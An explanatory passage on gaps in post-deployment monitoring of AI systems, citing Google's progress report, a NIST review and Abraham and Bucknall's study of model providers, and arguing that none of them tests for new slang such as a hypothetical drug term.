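Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes continuous monitoring after launch by automated systems and human reviewers. The company asks users for feedback, studies its logs for emerging patterns of use, and follows social media and reports from trusted partners. It also uses search to support answers that require fresh information. New slang could turn up in any of these sources, and the logs may show how people use a word before any dictionary defines it. But Google's account of this monitoring doesn't mention changes in vocabulary or any regular test for them.

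*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a review published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026, drew on 87 papers and three workshops and divided monitoring into six categories. None is specifically about language. The closest covers whether a system continues to work as intended, and its listed barriers include detecting drift and a lack of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One workshop participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" New slang involves both barriers, because the inputs drift and few people can label them correctly. Rao and colleagues also report that experts had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and that studying user logs can conflict with privacy.

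Outside researchers could run the recurring check, but six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Six of the nine also document substantial new safety testing for major releases.

Abraham and Bucknall propose further triggers for testing or disclosure: a large change in a model's capabilities or refusals, a shift in its responses to a large set of prompts, or a change to a component such as a safety filter. These would expose many silent updates. But if teenagers start calling a sedative "duskmilk" while the model and its filters stay the same, none of these triggers would be met unless someone had added the new word to the test prompts.
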